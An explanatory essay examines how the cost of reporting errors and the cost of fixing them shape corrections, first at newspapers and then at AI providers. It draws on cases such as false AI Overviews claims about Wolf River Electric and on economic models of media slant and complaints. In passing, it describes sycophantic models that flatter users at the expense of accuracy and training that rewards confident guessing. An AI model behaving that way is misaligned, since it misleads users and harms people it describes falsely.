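# How the cost of user feedback shapes the correction incentives of AI providers

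## What counts as an error, a complaint and a correction

Newspapers and AI systems both give the public false statements, and the person best placed to spot one is often an outsider, such as the subject of the story or a reader who knows the field. Reporting the mistake takes that person time and effort, and the publisher then has to decide whether checking the report and fixing the mistake is worth the trouble. Studies of newspaper accuracy go back to 1936, as Mike Ananny notes in a 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AI providers (the companies that develop a model, or offer one to users, and can change what it does) have faced the same decision for only a few years, so most of the evidence about what makes an organisation correct itself comes from the press.

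Two costs affect whether an error gets corrected. The complaint cost is the time, money and skill a person needs, and the risk they take, to report an error and press for a fix. The repair cost is what the publisher or provider spends to check the complaint and correct the error. Two similar cases illustrate both costs. A small British firm and a small American one each had to deal with a published accusation that was really about someone else.

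### A false accusation in a newspaper and in an AI answer

On 4 June 2025 the Bournemouth Echo, a local paper in the south of England, published an online article headlined "Two businesses named and shamed for not paying minimum wage". The tax authority, HMRC, had named Think Wraps Ltd and Spectrum Energy Ltd. The photograph under the headline showed Think Wraps and the firm next door, Think Signs Ltd, which HMRC had not named. The paper also posted the photograph on Facebook with the headline as its caption, so two shopfronts appeared above a claim about two businesses.

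Think Signs contacted the paper that day. The paper removed the photograph from the article and the Facebook post, and deleted a separate Facebook story. Think Signs then complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates many British newspapers. In *Think Signs Ltd v bournemouthecho.co.uk* (2026), IPSO's committee held that the Facebook posts were significantly misleading and that the paper had to publish corrections on Facebook.

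The American error came from Google's AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. In 2024, people who searched for Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, could read in these summaries the false claim that the state attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the filing that opened its defamation suit, alleges that none of the four sources Google cited supported the claim and that two never mentioned Wolf River. The attorney general had sued a group of other solar sellers in 2022 and, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison takes actions to protect consumers from deceptive conduct* (2024), four solar lenders in March 2024.

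Wolf River learned of the error from its customers. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024 and pressed the former customers for a reason. The company tried to correct the results with Google's own tools, failed, and sued in March 2025, citing about $388,000 in terminated contracts. A Google spokesperson said Google had acted quickly once it found out about the problem, but in November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the non-existent lawsuit. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). No court had ruled on the merits by then.

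Both firms persisted much longer than most people would, which is why a public record of their complaints exists. The two cases show how a complaint works, but not how often one succeeds.

### The steps of a complaint

Somebody has to notice the error, which is harder than it sounds. Think Signs saw its own premises on Facebook the day the picture went up. Wolf River had no similar chance to see the error, because the summaries appeared on other people's screens and the company noticed only the lost business. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning, another of the people in The Star's report, learned from people who contacted him that Microsoft's MSN portal had run his photograph above an AI-written story about a sexual misconduct trial.

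Then the person has to find somebody to tell. Silverman (2009), in *A Big Chance to Win Back the Public's Faith*, interviewed Scott Rosenberg, a co-founder of the online magazine Salon, who was setting up a public log of press errors called MediaBugs. Rosenberg thought that newsrooms often made it hard to find out how to file a complaint, and that a significant part of the public had given up. This was one editor's impression rather than a count, though he had experience handling Salon's corrections.

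The two firms' experiences differed most in the proof they needed. Think Signs could point at one photograph, while Wolf River had to prove a negative. Its lawyers attached copies of the answers and recorded the searches that produced them, then went through the cited sources one at a time to show what was not in them.

People who complain can also face a long wait. IPSO took almost six months, from 5 June to 2 December 2025, to conclude the Think Signs complaint, which concerned posts that were visible in their misleading form for less than a day. Wolf River waited while the error was still in place. Its court papers date the discovery of the error to about 2 September 2024, and a search in November 2025, some fourteen months later, turned up the same claim.

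If the publisher refuses, the last resort is to escalate. In *A question of accuracy*, Shah explains on behalf of the regulator IPSO that anyone can bring it an accuracy complaint. Wolf River's executives decided that their only choice was to sue. The company's general counsel signed the summons, and a firm with no lawyer on staff might well have stopped before suing.

People can drop out at any of these steps, and the publisher never hears from those who do. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an article or an answer was right.

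### Informing a publisher and pressing it

Some complaints give a publisher new information. The news site Somerset Live reported in a headline that a barbershop in Bath was closing down after 30 years, when it was actually for sale. According to HoldtheFrontPage, a news site about the regional press, Somerset Live learned of the mistake only through the involvement of IPSO, the press regulator, and then amended the story with a correction. Knowing about the mistake seems to have been enough for it to act, although the regulator's involvement may have helped.

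Other complaints press a publisher to act on an error it already knows about. The Think Signs case contains both kinds. The firm's first message alerted the Echo to the error, and the photograph was taken down the same day. But the Echo then denied breaching the editors' code. It offered a clarification at the foot of a paywalled article, and later offered to lift the paywall, but it never offered a correction on Facebook, where the misleading posts had been, and it took a ruling to get one.

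A one-click report button makes it easier to tell a publisher about an error and should bring in reports from people who would otherwise not have bothered, but by itself it gives the publisher no new reason to act on them. Rosenberg made much the same objection to private emails, which left a news organisation free to carry on as if nothing were wrong. MediaBugs would instead make the report, the reply and the outcome public.

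Rosenberg had borrowed the idea from software. He told Silverman that programmers are grateful for bug reports, whereas journalists feel a "mark of shame". AI providers are software companies and might share that gratitude, especially for reports of faults that a programmer can reproduce and then remove. Whether an AI error is that kind of fault depends on where the answer came from.

### How a language model produces an answer

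A language model computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model contains no stored sentence about Wolf River Electric that an engineer could look up and edit.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that this process leads to false statements, or hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The model can learn spelling from patterns that recur in many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If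 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts about small local firms are plausibly of this kind. If so, the subjects with the least public information about them are also the most likely to be harmed by invented facts. However, the bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining and is not an error rate for a finished product that can search the web.

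Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews research in which training on human feedback improved truthfulness in several evaluations. According to the same review, however, training and testing can also reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and a system tuned to human preferences can drift towards answers that merely sound right.

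Many products also search the web and supply text from the results to the model, which uses it to write an answer. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traced false statements back to training data, separates cases where the data contained the correct fact, cases where it contained a wrong or out-of-context one, and cases where it contained neither. For tasks based on supplied documents, it adds another source of error, an inference that the documents do not support. In Wolf River's account, the pages were real and concerned lawsuits against other solar companies, but the answer placed Wolf River among the defendants. This looks like an unsupported inference, though only Google can confirm it.

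The provider usually also writes standing instructions about things such as tone or which requests to refuse, and the model receives them along with the user's messages. Users don't normally see these instructions. A provider can change them to alter the model's behaviour in every conversation at once, without new training.

Answers also vary because the software generally chooses among the likely next words with some randomness, and a small change in the question can bring in different web pages. Wolf River Electric quotes six versions of the lawsuit claim. Two came from the same search, "wolf river electric lawsuit". In one, the company was currently facing a suit; in the other, the attorney general had sued it in 2022. A different search produced an answer that dated the suit to March 2024 and wrongly described Wolf River as a lender. Another added settlements that had returned over $300,000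 to consumers.

### What differs between a news error and an AI error

Every reader of a newspaper edition sees the same printed error, the person it harms can point to it, and the paper can print a correction. An error in an AI answer usually has none of these properties. ChatGPT produced a false claim of embezzlement against the American radio host Mark Walters in an answer to one journalist, who checked the claim and did not believe it. If the journalist had told no one, Walters might never have known.

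Correcting one wording of an error may not stop it from reappearing in another. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google, alleging that its AI Overviews in May 2025 included the false claim that he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint adds a version from June 2026, long after he says he told Google of the error, in which he was serving the sentence in Butner, North Carolina. These allegations are unproven. If they are true, they blur the line between informing a provider and pressing it, because a provider that knows about one false statement can truthfully say that it had not heard of the next.

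The Echo could post a correction on its Facebook page and reach roughly the same audience it had misled. An AI provider may have logs showing who received a false answer, but it has no customary place to notify those people.

The contrast is less sharp in some cases. Ananny's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites research showing that online newspapers also update stories constantly and sometimes fix errors without comment. The Echo's readers did not all see the same thing either, since Facebook users got the picture and the caption while only subscribers could read which firms HMRC had named. AI Overviews are less private than a chatbot conversation because a worried firm can at least run the search itself, but it cannot inspect how the answer was produced. Ananny argues that journalists who use generative AI face errors whose causes lie in proprietary data and models that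 they can neither inspect nor change, and a solar contractor is in the same position.

### Factual errors and behavioural errors

A factual error is a false statement of fact in an article or an AI answer. The code that IPSO enforces requires a correction only when an inaccuracy is significant. Shah quotes the regulator's head of complaints, who says the test is whether the inaccuracy distorted the reader's understanding, which a typing mistake generally doesn't do. The decision can also depend on context. IPSO's committee accepted the Echo's photograph in the article, where the text identified the right firms, but found the same photograph misleading on Facebook, where nothing identified them.

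A behavioural error is a fault in how a model acts across many conversations. One example is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A more serious one is encouraging people to harm themselves. Such errors can go unreported because users may not notice them. A flattered user, for instance, may simply be pleased. They are also harder to prove. One flattering reply is weak evidence, because the fault lies in how often the model flatters users and which users it flatters, and each user sees only their own conversations. Similarly, a newspaper's corrections column fixes errors in individual articles, so it can't address a slant across hundreds of articles that are each accurate.

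### Correction and suppression

A correction replaces a false statement with a true one, with or without a public notice, whereas suppression stops a system from producing a statement without replacing it with a true one. IPSO treats the difference as decisive. Its committee praised the Echo for removing the photograph within the day, but held that removal alone did not correct the record. The Echo's new posts had to state that HMRC had not said Think Signs underpaid anyone.

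The Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for factors such as age and sex, so a reader might mistake a worrying result for a healthy one. Google responded with suppression, removing the summaries for some of those searches. TechSpot reported that slightly reworded searches still brought them up, though Storyboard18 noted that none appeared for the variations tested several hours later. Google said it does not comment on individual removals. Neither TechSpot nor Storyboard18 mentions any notice to people who had already read the figures.

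Suppression is sometimes the better choice. A provider that does not know the true answer to a medical question does less harm by showing no answer. Blocking a claim also likely costs less than correcting it, because nobody has to establish what is true. The law may require no more than that. In 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims, Richard Connor reported for the broadcaster DW, and Google said it would appeal. For Wolf River, a reliable block on the invented lawsuit would protect future sales, but it would not tell customers who had already cancelled that the claim was false.

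## Economic models of complaints and corrections

Two groups of economic models explain why an AI provider might leave an error uncorrected without being careless or malicious. One describes what a news outlet prints when it cares about its reputation, and the other describes when dissatisfied customers complain. Neither was developed for AI, and some of their assumptions fit chatbots badly.

### Why an outlet that wants to seem accurate slants its reports

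*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) argues that an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy may slant its reports towards what its readers already believe, even if those readers want only the truth.

Their model has a single outlet and a question with two possible answers, for example whether a drug is safe or harmful. The outlet is either high-quality or normal, and readers don't know which. A high-quality outlet always learns the truth and reports it. A normal outlet gets a tip that is right more often than not, and it can report either answer. Readers see the report, may later learn the truth, and revise their opinion of the outlet. The outlet's future profit rises with that opinion.

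Suppose, for example, that readers think it 70% likely that the drug is safe, a normal outlet's tips are right 80% of the time, and readers never find out the truth. They would then expect a high-quality outlet to report "safe" 70% of the time, but an honest normal outlet to do so only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because its mistakes move the share of "safe" reports closer to 50%. A "safe" report is therefore weak evidence that the outlet is of high quality. If readers began with a 20% belief that it was, a "safe" report would raise that belief to 22% and a "harmful" report would lower it to 16%.

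The readers are not being stupid here. A newspaper that announces cold fusion (Gentzkow and Shapiro's example) probably does have poor sources or poor judgement. But a normal outlet can see how its readers reason, and it gains by printing "safe" when its tip pointed to "harmful". It can't do this every time, because then only high-quality outlets would ever print "harmful" and the unwelcome report would become proof of quality. The outlet ends up misreporting just often enough that both reports earn it the same reputation. With readers' prior belief written as θ and the accuracy of the tips as π, the share of unwelcome tips it misreports is

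(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

In the example, this share is about 21%. It rises as readers become more sure of themselves and falls as the outlet's information improves. If few outlets are of high quality, a rule forcing the outlet to report honestly would raise its profits and leave readers no worse off.

### What changes when the truth comes out

After-the-fact verification is the chance that readers later learn whether a report was true. In the model, only a normal outlet can publish a report that turns out to be false, so such a report destroys its reputation completely. The outlet has to weigh the small gain from pleasing readers who never learn the truth against the large loss of reputation among readers who do.

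Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that the outlet's slant disappears once the probability of verification exceeds a threshold below 100%, and that under this threshold slant decreases as verification becomes more likely. In the drug example the threshold is about 28%, assuming the outlet has no prior leaning and its profits rise in proportion to its reputation.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence comes from subjects where outcomes are known quickly. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people act on weather forecasts, so forecasters might be accurate because the stakes are high, not because their errors are quickly exposed. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked at sport, where people have strong feelings but little depends on the forecast. They compared the picks of New York Times sports editors between 1994 and 2000 with the betting line. The editors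 picked the Giants, a local football team, more often than average and the Jets, the other local team, less often, with no overall favouritism towards New York. Similarly, stock analysts are more optimistic about firms with volatile earnings, where a wrong forecast is harder to distinguish from bad luck, although the researcher who documented this thought the analysts were trying to please the firms to get information from them.

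Rival outlets can also verify a report. In an extension of the model, one outlet has a scoop and the others learn the truth and report on it. With more rivals, a reader is more likely to see the first outlet contradicted, so that outlet slants its report less. If one owner controls all the outlets and they share a reputation, they no longer check each other, because each confirms what the first one printed. For a similar reason, asking a second product from the same AI provider to check the first might be a weak test, particularly if both run on the same model.

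Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) are less hopeful about competition in *The Market for News*. In their model, readers dislike both news that contradicts their beliefs and obvious distortion. If all readers share a belief, two competing papers slant towards it as a single paper would, but charge less. If readers disagree, the papers divide the market and move to opposite extremes, though someone who read both could piece together an unbiased account.

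The two theories predict different effects of verification. Readers who want accuracy will abandon an outlet that turns out to be wrong, but readers who want confirmation may not care. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that try to separate the two motives, including one that estimates that readers weigh accuracy and confirmation about equally. It also cites evidence that adding fact-checks makes people rate an outlet as more accurate but barely increases demand for it among readers who already share its politics. So verification probably restrains slant, but less than Gentzkow and Shapiro's model alone predicts.

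The model applies best to AI in the case where readers never learn the truth. A person who rates a chatbot's answer without checking it is in that position, and will tend to rate answers higher when they match what the person already believed. A provider that trains on such ratings could end up with a sycophantic model even if every rater wanted accuracy.

Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a news outlet with equal numbers of readers on each side of a question reports honestly, because any slant that pleases one half displeases the other. A chatbot lacks this incentive because it answers each user separately and can agree with users on both sides.

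### When readers have to pay to check

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's basic model, the truth either comes out on its own or doesn't, but in practice somebody usually has to look for it. Foerster (2023), in *A theory of media bias and disinformation*, includes the cost of looking in a model of an outlet that may be trying to persuade its readers to do something, such as buy a treatment or vote for a party. When the outlet has no news, it can either admit it or invent a story. Readers can incur this cost to find out what the outlet knew. If they catch it lying, its reputation suffers in proportion to how far the lie moved their beliefs.

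Few readers check a story, because checking is worthwhile only if the result might change what they do. Readers who are already sure, in either direction, don't bother. In one of Foerster's numerical examples, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reader and a check costs 0.2. The only readers who check a favourable story are those who initially gave the claim about a 3% to 22% chance of being true, because the story moves them from strong doubt to uncertainty. In this example, an outlet with an agenda and no news invents a story roughly 24% of the time.

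When checking is easier, more readers check and the outlet fabricates less. Fabrication can't fall to zero, because if the outlet never lied, readers would have no reason to check, and it could then lie without being caught.

The result about fabrication applies only loosely to language models, because they do not plan their hallucinations the way Foerster's outlet plans its lies. The result about who checks applies much better, because it depends on the readers. According to Wolf River, a customer could have discovered that the lawsuit claim was false by opening the sources Google cited. But a household choosing a solar installer can hire another one instead, and if the alternatives are nearly as good, checking is not worth even a few minutes of reading.

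AI summaries may also reduce checking. Capozza and colleagues describe a field experiment in which a browser extension hid Google's AI Overviews from some users. The Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8%. Many of the lost clicks would have had nothing to do with checking accuracy, but a person who never opens a source can't notice that it differs from the summary.

### When the outlet can keep the truth from coming out

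A higher chance of verification has a drawback if the outlet can avoid verification by staying silent. *A Theory of Media Self-Silence* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2015) considers a newspaper with a tip about a corruption scandal. If the newspaper prints the story, a court case or an inquiry may follow, and readers may learn whether the story was right. If it prints something routine instead, readers never hear of the matter.

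The newspaper again has high or normal quality, and a normal one knows that it is worse than readers' average guess. As before, its initial reputation is 20% and its tips are right 80% of the time. If readers expect it to print its tips honestly, a story that proves true raises its reputation to about 24%, and one that proves false reduces it to zero. On average, printing a tip leaves a normal newspaper's reputation at 19%, slightly below the 20% it could keep by saying nothing. It therefore suppresses some of its tips, and suppresses more as verification becomes more likely. This result holds unless readers were already nearly certain that there was a scandal, and it is the opposite of what Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would suggest.

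A good reputation makes the newspaper even more cautious, since it has more to lose. The theory fits what happened in January 1998, when Newsweek held back the Lewinsky story and the far less influential Drudge Report published it. Newsweek's editor later said that getting it wrong could have been a mortal blow to the magazine's reputation. One anecdote can't establish the mechanism, and an editor with weak sources also has honest reasons to wait.

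If outsiders get better at exposing false answers on some subject, an AI provider can likewise stop answering instead of improving its answers, and stopping is often cheaper. Unlike a newspaper's readers, who can't see the story it dropped, a chatbot's user can see that it declined to answer. But a search page that no longer shows an AI summary gives no sign that one used to be there.

### Leaving and complaining

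In these models, readers punish a bad outlet only by thinking less of it, and never write in. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that voice should complement exit and sometimes replace it. When customers leave, a firm learns that something is wrong but not what. Wolf River had this problem when its customers cancelled.

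Hirschman was unsure how competition affects voice. Customers with nowhere else to go have more reason to complain, but a firm has less reason to listen to people who can't leave. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) tried to resolve this in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* with a model and a large test on US airlines.

In the model, a customer who suffers a failure can pay a cost to complain. The firm can then offer a concession, and a customer who gets none leaves for good. Two conditions must hold for anyone to complain. The concession has to be worth at least the complaint cost, and the firm has to value the customer's future business at more than the concession. The largest concession a firm will make is

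δ / [1 − δ(1 − s)] × (price − unit cost),

where s is the chance of a failure in each period and δ is the weight the firm puts on next period's money relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, s is 10% and the firm earns £1 per period from a customer, it will concede up to £4.74. With a complaint cost of £5, nobody complains. If the margin doubles to £2, the limit doubles to £9.47 and complaining makes sense.

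Fierce competition lowers a firm's margins and so removes its reason to respond to complaints. Digitopoly's *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), a blog post by Gans, compares a firm with market power to someone who wants to talk before a separation. A pure monopoly may not respond either, because its customers will come back whatever it does. The model therefore predicts the most complaints where a firm is dominant but its customers still have an alternative.

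For the test, Gans and colleagues bought every tweet that mentioned one of the seven largest US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. After they removed retweets and irrelevant messages, about 3.86 million remained. They matched tweets to cities, mainly by the home town in the user's profile, and counted how many of each airline's daily flights from each city were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late. They compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so that a snowstorm affecting all of them would not distort the result.

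People complained more when service got worse, though the effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation in an airline's delays and cancellations was associated with a rise of 0.078 standard deviations in tweets about the airline. The response was about 85% stronger where the airline ran 30% to 50% of a city's flights than where it ran under 15%, and more than twice as strong where it ran over half. Tweets that mentioned punctuality rose twice as much as the rest, which suggests that passengers weren't tweeting more only because delays gave them spare time.

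The airlines replied to 21.4% of tweets, and to about 35% of those addressed to their accounts. They were more likely to reply to people from cities they dominated and to people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. Follower count made no consistent difference, except that the airlines replied much more to the 1% of people with the most followers. This suggests that the airlines attended to valuable customers more than to the risk of a public scene, although the data leave out private replies.

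However, a firm can reply to a complaint without fixing the problem. In slides from the FTC (2016), the American competition and consumer protection agency, a discussant asks whether voice disciplines firms at all. The study establishes that delays and market power affect complaints, but not that complaints made flights more punctual.

The model also gives a company no reason to respond when the person complaining is not a customer. Someone defamed by an AI answer can complain (voice) but has no business to withdraw (exit). The people who read the false summary about Wolf River cancelled their contracts with that company, and nothing suggests that they stopped using Google.

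### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how the complaint cost and the repair cost interact. An AI product shows the same error to 10,000 people, and 500 of them notice it. These 500 value complaining at amounts spread evenly from £0 to £10, and each complains if that amount exceeds the complaint cost. Each valid complaint that the provider ignores costs it £20, perhaps in lost business. Repairing the error costs £2,000.

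Suppose an error affects 500 users and would cost the provider £2,000 to fix, while each complaint it ignores costs it £20. If complaining costs a user £9.50 in time and trouble, only the keenest 5% do it. Ignoring those 25 complaints costs the provider £500, so it leaves the error in place. If a simpler form cuts the cost of complaining to £5, half of the users complain. Ignoring 250 complaints would cost £5,000, so the provider fixes the error. The decision changes at 100 complaints, which corresponds to a complaint cost of £8.

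The simpler form may also attract mistaken complaints. Suppose it brings in 1,000 of them alongside the 250 valid ones, and the provider must spend £3 checking each complaint. Checking costs £3,750 and repair another £2,000, for a total of £5,750. Ignoring every complaint still costs £5,000, so it is again the cheaper choice. If each ignored valid complaint cost £25 instead of £20, ignoring them all would cost £6,250, and checking and repair would be cheaper.

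| Case | Valid complaints | Mistaken complaints | Cost of ignoring | Cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint cost £9.50 | 25 | 0 | £500 | £2,000 | Ignore |
| Complaint cost £5 | 250 | 0 | £5,000 | £2,000 | Repair |
| £5, with mistaken complaints | 250 | 1,000 | £5,000 | £5,750 | Ignore |
| Same, at £25 per ignored complaint | 250 | 1,000 | £6,250 | £5,750 | Repair |

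The first two rows leave out the checking cost, but including it would change neither decision. In the third row, however, the provider would choose repair if checking cost less than £2.40 per complaint, or if there were fewer than 750 mistaken complaints. So complaints that are easy to make can overload a channel, as the backlogs of software flaw reports also suggest. Instead of making complaining harder, a provider could get the same result by sorting complaints more cheaply, without turning away people who were right.

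### Which assumptions matter, and which fail for AI

The most important figure in the example is the £20 that ignoring a complaint costs the provider. The provider responds only to this cost, not to the harm the error does. It loses nothing from the 9,500 people who believed the false answer or the 250 who noticed the error but kept quiet. The cost of ignoring a complaint may be close to zero for a free user, and it may be zero for a non-customer like Wolf River until a court or a reporter takes up the case.

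The example also assumes that 10,000 people see the error in the same form, as they would in a newspaper article. Chatbot answers vary, so 250 complaints about one false claim might look like 250 separate problems, none frequent enough to justify spending £2,000. But if a provider can recognise that the complaints concern the same claim, it need only check that claim once, and £3 per complaint is far too high an estimate.

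A third assumption is that £2,000 buys a complete repair. The author James Keene alleges that a false claim about him reappeared in a new form after he reported the error to Google. A provider that expects this has less reason to pay for the first repair. The assumption can also understate the benefit of a repair, because one change to a model or its instructions might remove thousands of similar errors, including many that nobody reported.

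The example also fixes the value of complaining in advance, whereas in Gans and colleagues' model people complain because they expect it to have an effect. If a provider ignores complaints, users will learn to complain less, and the error will look less and less worth repairing.

Mistaken complaints can do more harm than they do in the example, where each one just costs £3. Gans and colleagues exclude false complaints by assuming that the firm can verify every failure, and they leave the problem to later research. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers think less of an outlet that contradicts their beliefs. Users who react the same way will complain about true answers as well as false ones, and their mistakes will favour what they already believed. A provider that saved the £3,750 by skipping the checks and giving complainants what they asked for would have a cheap, responsive complaint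 channel that made its answers less accurate.

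## Surveys of newspaper errors: how few were reported or corrected

In the worked example, an error can survive because too few people complain or because ignoring the complaints is cheaper than acting on them. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, collected evidence on both for American newspapers. He asked people who appeared in news stories whether the stories were accurate and whether they had reported any errors to the paper, then checked which stories the papers had corrected.

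### Ten newspapers and 23 corrections

Maier's largest study of corrections, which he presented in 2007, covered ten dailies, from the Boulder Daily Camera to the Philadelphia Inquirer. According to the online magazine Slate, researchers clipped every local, bylined story from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400 from each paper, except the Inquirer and the Detroit Free Press, from which they took 200 each, for a total of 3,600. They sent a questionnaire about each story to someone named in it who had first-hand knowledge of the events. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) adds that they mailed no questionnaires until they had finished clipping, so that reporters would not learn that someone was checking their work.

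About 69% of these people replied. They identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, so about half of the stories with a completed questionnaire had at least one error. The study counted only "hard" errors, such as a wrong name or address, and left out complaints that a story was misleading. The papers published corrections for 23 of the 1,220 stories, or 1.9%, and no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

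The 1,220 figure refers to stories, which had about two errors each on average. Some press accounts treat it as the number of errors, and Newswatch uses it both ways. If each correction dealt with a single error, the papers corrected fewer than 1% of the errors.

According to Maier's *Let's Talk* in Nieman Reports, the people he surveyed said they had told the paper about errors in 130 of the stories. Those complaints led to four corrections.

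| Flawed stories | Number | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source told the paper | 130 | 4 | 3.1% |
| All others | 1,090 | 19 | 1.7% |
| Total | 1,220 | 23 | 1.9% |

The gap between 3.1% and 1.7% is too small to establish that telling the paper about an error made a correction more likely. With only four corrections, the true rate for reported stories could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Even 8% would be low, and it would surprise most journalists. Maier cites survey research in which a majority of American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

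Most people who found an error did not report it, and the papers rarely published a correction when someone did. Fixing only one of these problems would not have helped much. If all 1,220 sources had complained and the papers had still responded at the same 3% rate, they would have corrected about 38 stories. If the papers had corrected all 130 stories they heard about, but nobody else had complained, the total would have been 149, or 12%. These estimates are rough, and the first is probably too high, since people who stayed silent were more likely to have found something trivial.

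### How far to trust the people in the story

Maier took his sources' word for what was wrong. That is reasonable for the spelling of their own names, but less so for what they told a reporter weeks earlier. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) report in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* that misquotation was the most common factual complaint in the larger American survey that the ten-paper study followed up, and came up in 21% of stories. A reporter with good notes might dispute many of those complaints. The paper also describes a 1982 study in which reporters often insisted that their stories were accurate. Its author concluded that much of the perceived error was a difference of opinion. Editors may therefore have checked and rejected some of the 126 complaints that led to no correction.

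I would not expect this to explain most of them away.

Researchers in Ireland fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves, without relying on sources, and found errors in 29 (54%). This is close to the rates that sources report, though the sample was small.

Most of the errors were minor. American sources gave them an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and Slate mentions wrong job titles and ages as typical. An editor might reasonably decide not to print a correction for a wrong job title, and Maier doubts that correcting every error would be desirable. The papers seemed more willing to correct front-page stories and stories with serious or numerous errors, but 23 corrections are too few to confirm the pattern. The pattern matters because the 1.9% figure would greatly understate the record of a paper that fixes its worst errors and ignores the trivial ones.

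Porlezza and colleagues used the same method on five regional dailies in Switzerland and five in Italy. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories and 52% of the Italian ones, compared with 48% in the American survey. Only 15% of the Italians replied, so the Italian figure is weak evidence. The Swiss figure may be higher because the Swiss sources were stricter, as they rated the errors as less severe than the Americans did. The study has no correction rates to compare because Swiss and Italian papers had no corrections columns, so frequent errors were evidently not enough to make a newspaper set one up.

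### Why people kept quiet

Many of Maier's sources thought the error too small to bother with. Others thought a correction would do little to set the record straight, and some feared that the paper would retaliate. That fear is easier to understand because government officials, who have to keep dealing with the local paper, made up 37% of the sources in the larger American survey.

In Maier's earlier study of the Raleigh News & Observer, 262 sources said they had found mistakes, but only about three of them (1%) had contacted the paper. John Solomon, who covered the study for the radio programme On the Media, reported that some sources did not know whom to speak to and others did not think anyone would pay attention. The programme also cited the case of Jayson Blair, the New York Times reporter who fabricated parts of his stories. Few of the people he misrepresented complained to the Times.

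A phone number or a link helps people who don't know whom to contact, but not people who expect the paper to ignore them, and according to Maier's figures that expectation was correct. Nearly all of the ten papers already printed an invitation to report mistakes, with instructions. As in Gans and colleagues' model, people who expected no response had little reason to complain, even if complaining was easy.

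Maier's sources were also unusually well placed to complain, since they knew the facts and most could easily have seen the story. A chatbot user often asks a question because they don't know the answer, and someone a chatbot describes falsely may never see the description. Both differences suggest that AI users report fewer than one error in ten. But pressing a button in a chat window takes much less effort than telephoning a newsroom, and Maier's surveys can't show which effect is larger.

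### What happened to the complaints

Maier suggests that editors may have been reluctant to admit mistakes in public, or that complaints reached the wrong person. The Washington Post's experience supports the second explanation. Andrew Alexander became the Post's ombudsman, a semi-independent judge of complaints against the paper, in early 2009. About a month later he gained access to its internal database of correction requests and found hundreds outstanding, a few of them from 2004. In a column quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, he wrote that in some cases nobody had told the reporter about the request. Many readers never heard whether the paper had rejected their requests.

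The backlog overstates the number of errors the Post left uncorrected. Alexander told the Columbia Journalism Review that the local news desk alone had more than 160 open requests. He said editors had already decided against a correction for many of them but had never closed the file. When readers complained to him about a refusal, he usually thought the Post had been right.

The Post summoned 30 editors and other staff for training and cleared the backlog. Yet in December 2009 Alexander found that errors still routinely went uncorrected for weeks or months. iMediaEthics' *Washington Post Ombudsman Admits Errors Still Go Uncorrected For Long Periods* lists some of his examples. The Post had put the cost of health-care legislation at $1.2 billion instead of $1.2 trillion, and took nearly three weeks to correct the figure after a reader wrote in. It took more than ten weeks to correct a caption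 that placed a Navy officer in the Coast Guard.

Anyone could have checked either fact in minutes, so the work of correcting them does not explain the delay. A better explanation is that, as Alexander wrote, reporters and editors could neglect requests "with little consequence". The Post later began notifying section editors about any request more than 14 days old and pestering them until they dealt with it. Alexander reported that by mid-2010 the paper was handling most corrections within days. Readers complained in the same way as before, but editors now found it more of a nuisance to ignore them. This is one ombudsman's account of one paper, and his own columns had embarrassed the editors in the meantime, so the reminders may not fully explain the improvement.

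A newspaper's interest in correcting errors can also conflict with its reporters' interests. Porlezza and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by not cooperating, although everyone would gain if all cooperated. A journalist who corrects every mistake looks less accurate than a colleague who corrects none. In his previous job running a Washington bureau, Alexander used error and correction rates to help decide his staff's pay rises. That rewards care before publication but also gives reporters a reason to keep quiet about mistakes afterwards. An AI provider that judged its teams by the number of confirmed faults in their product would create the same problem.

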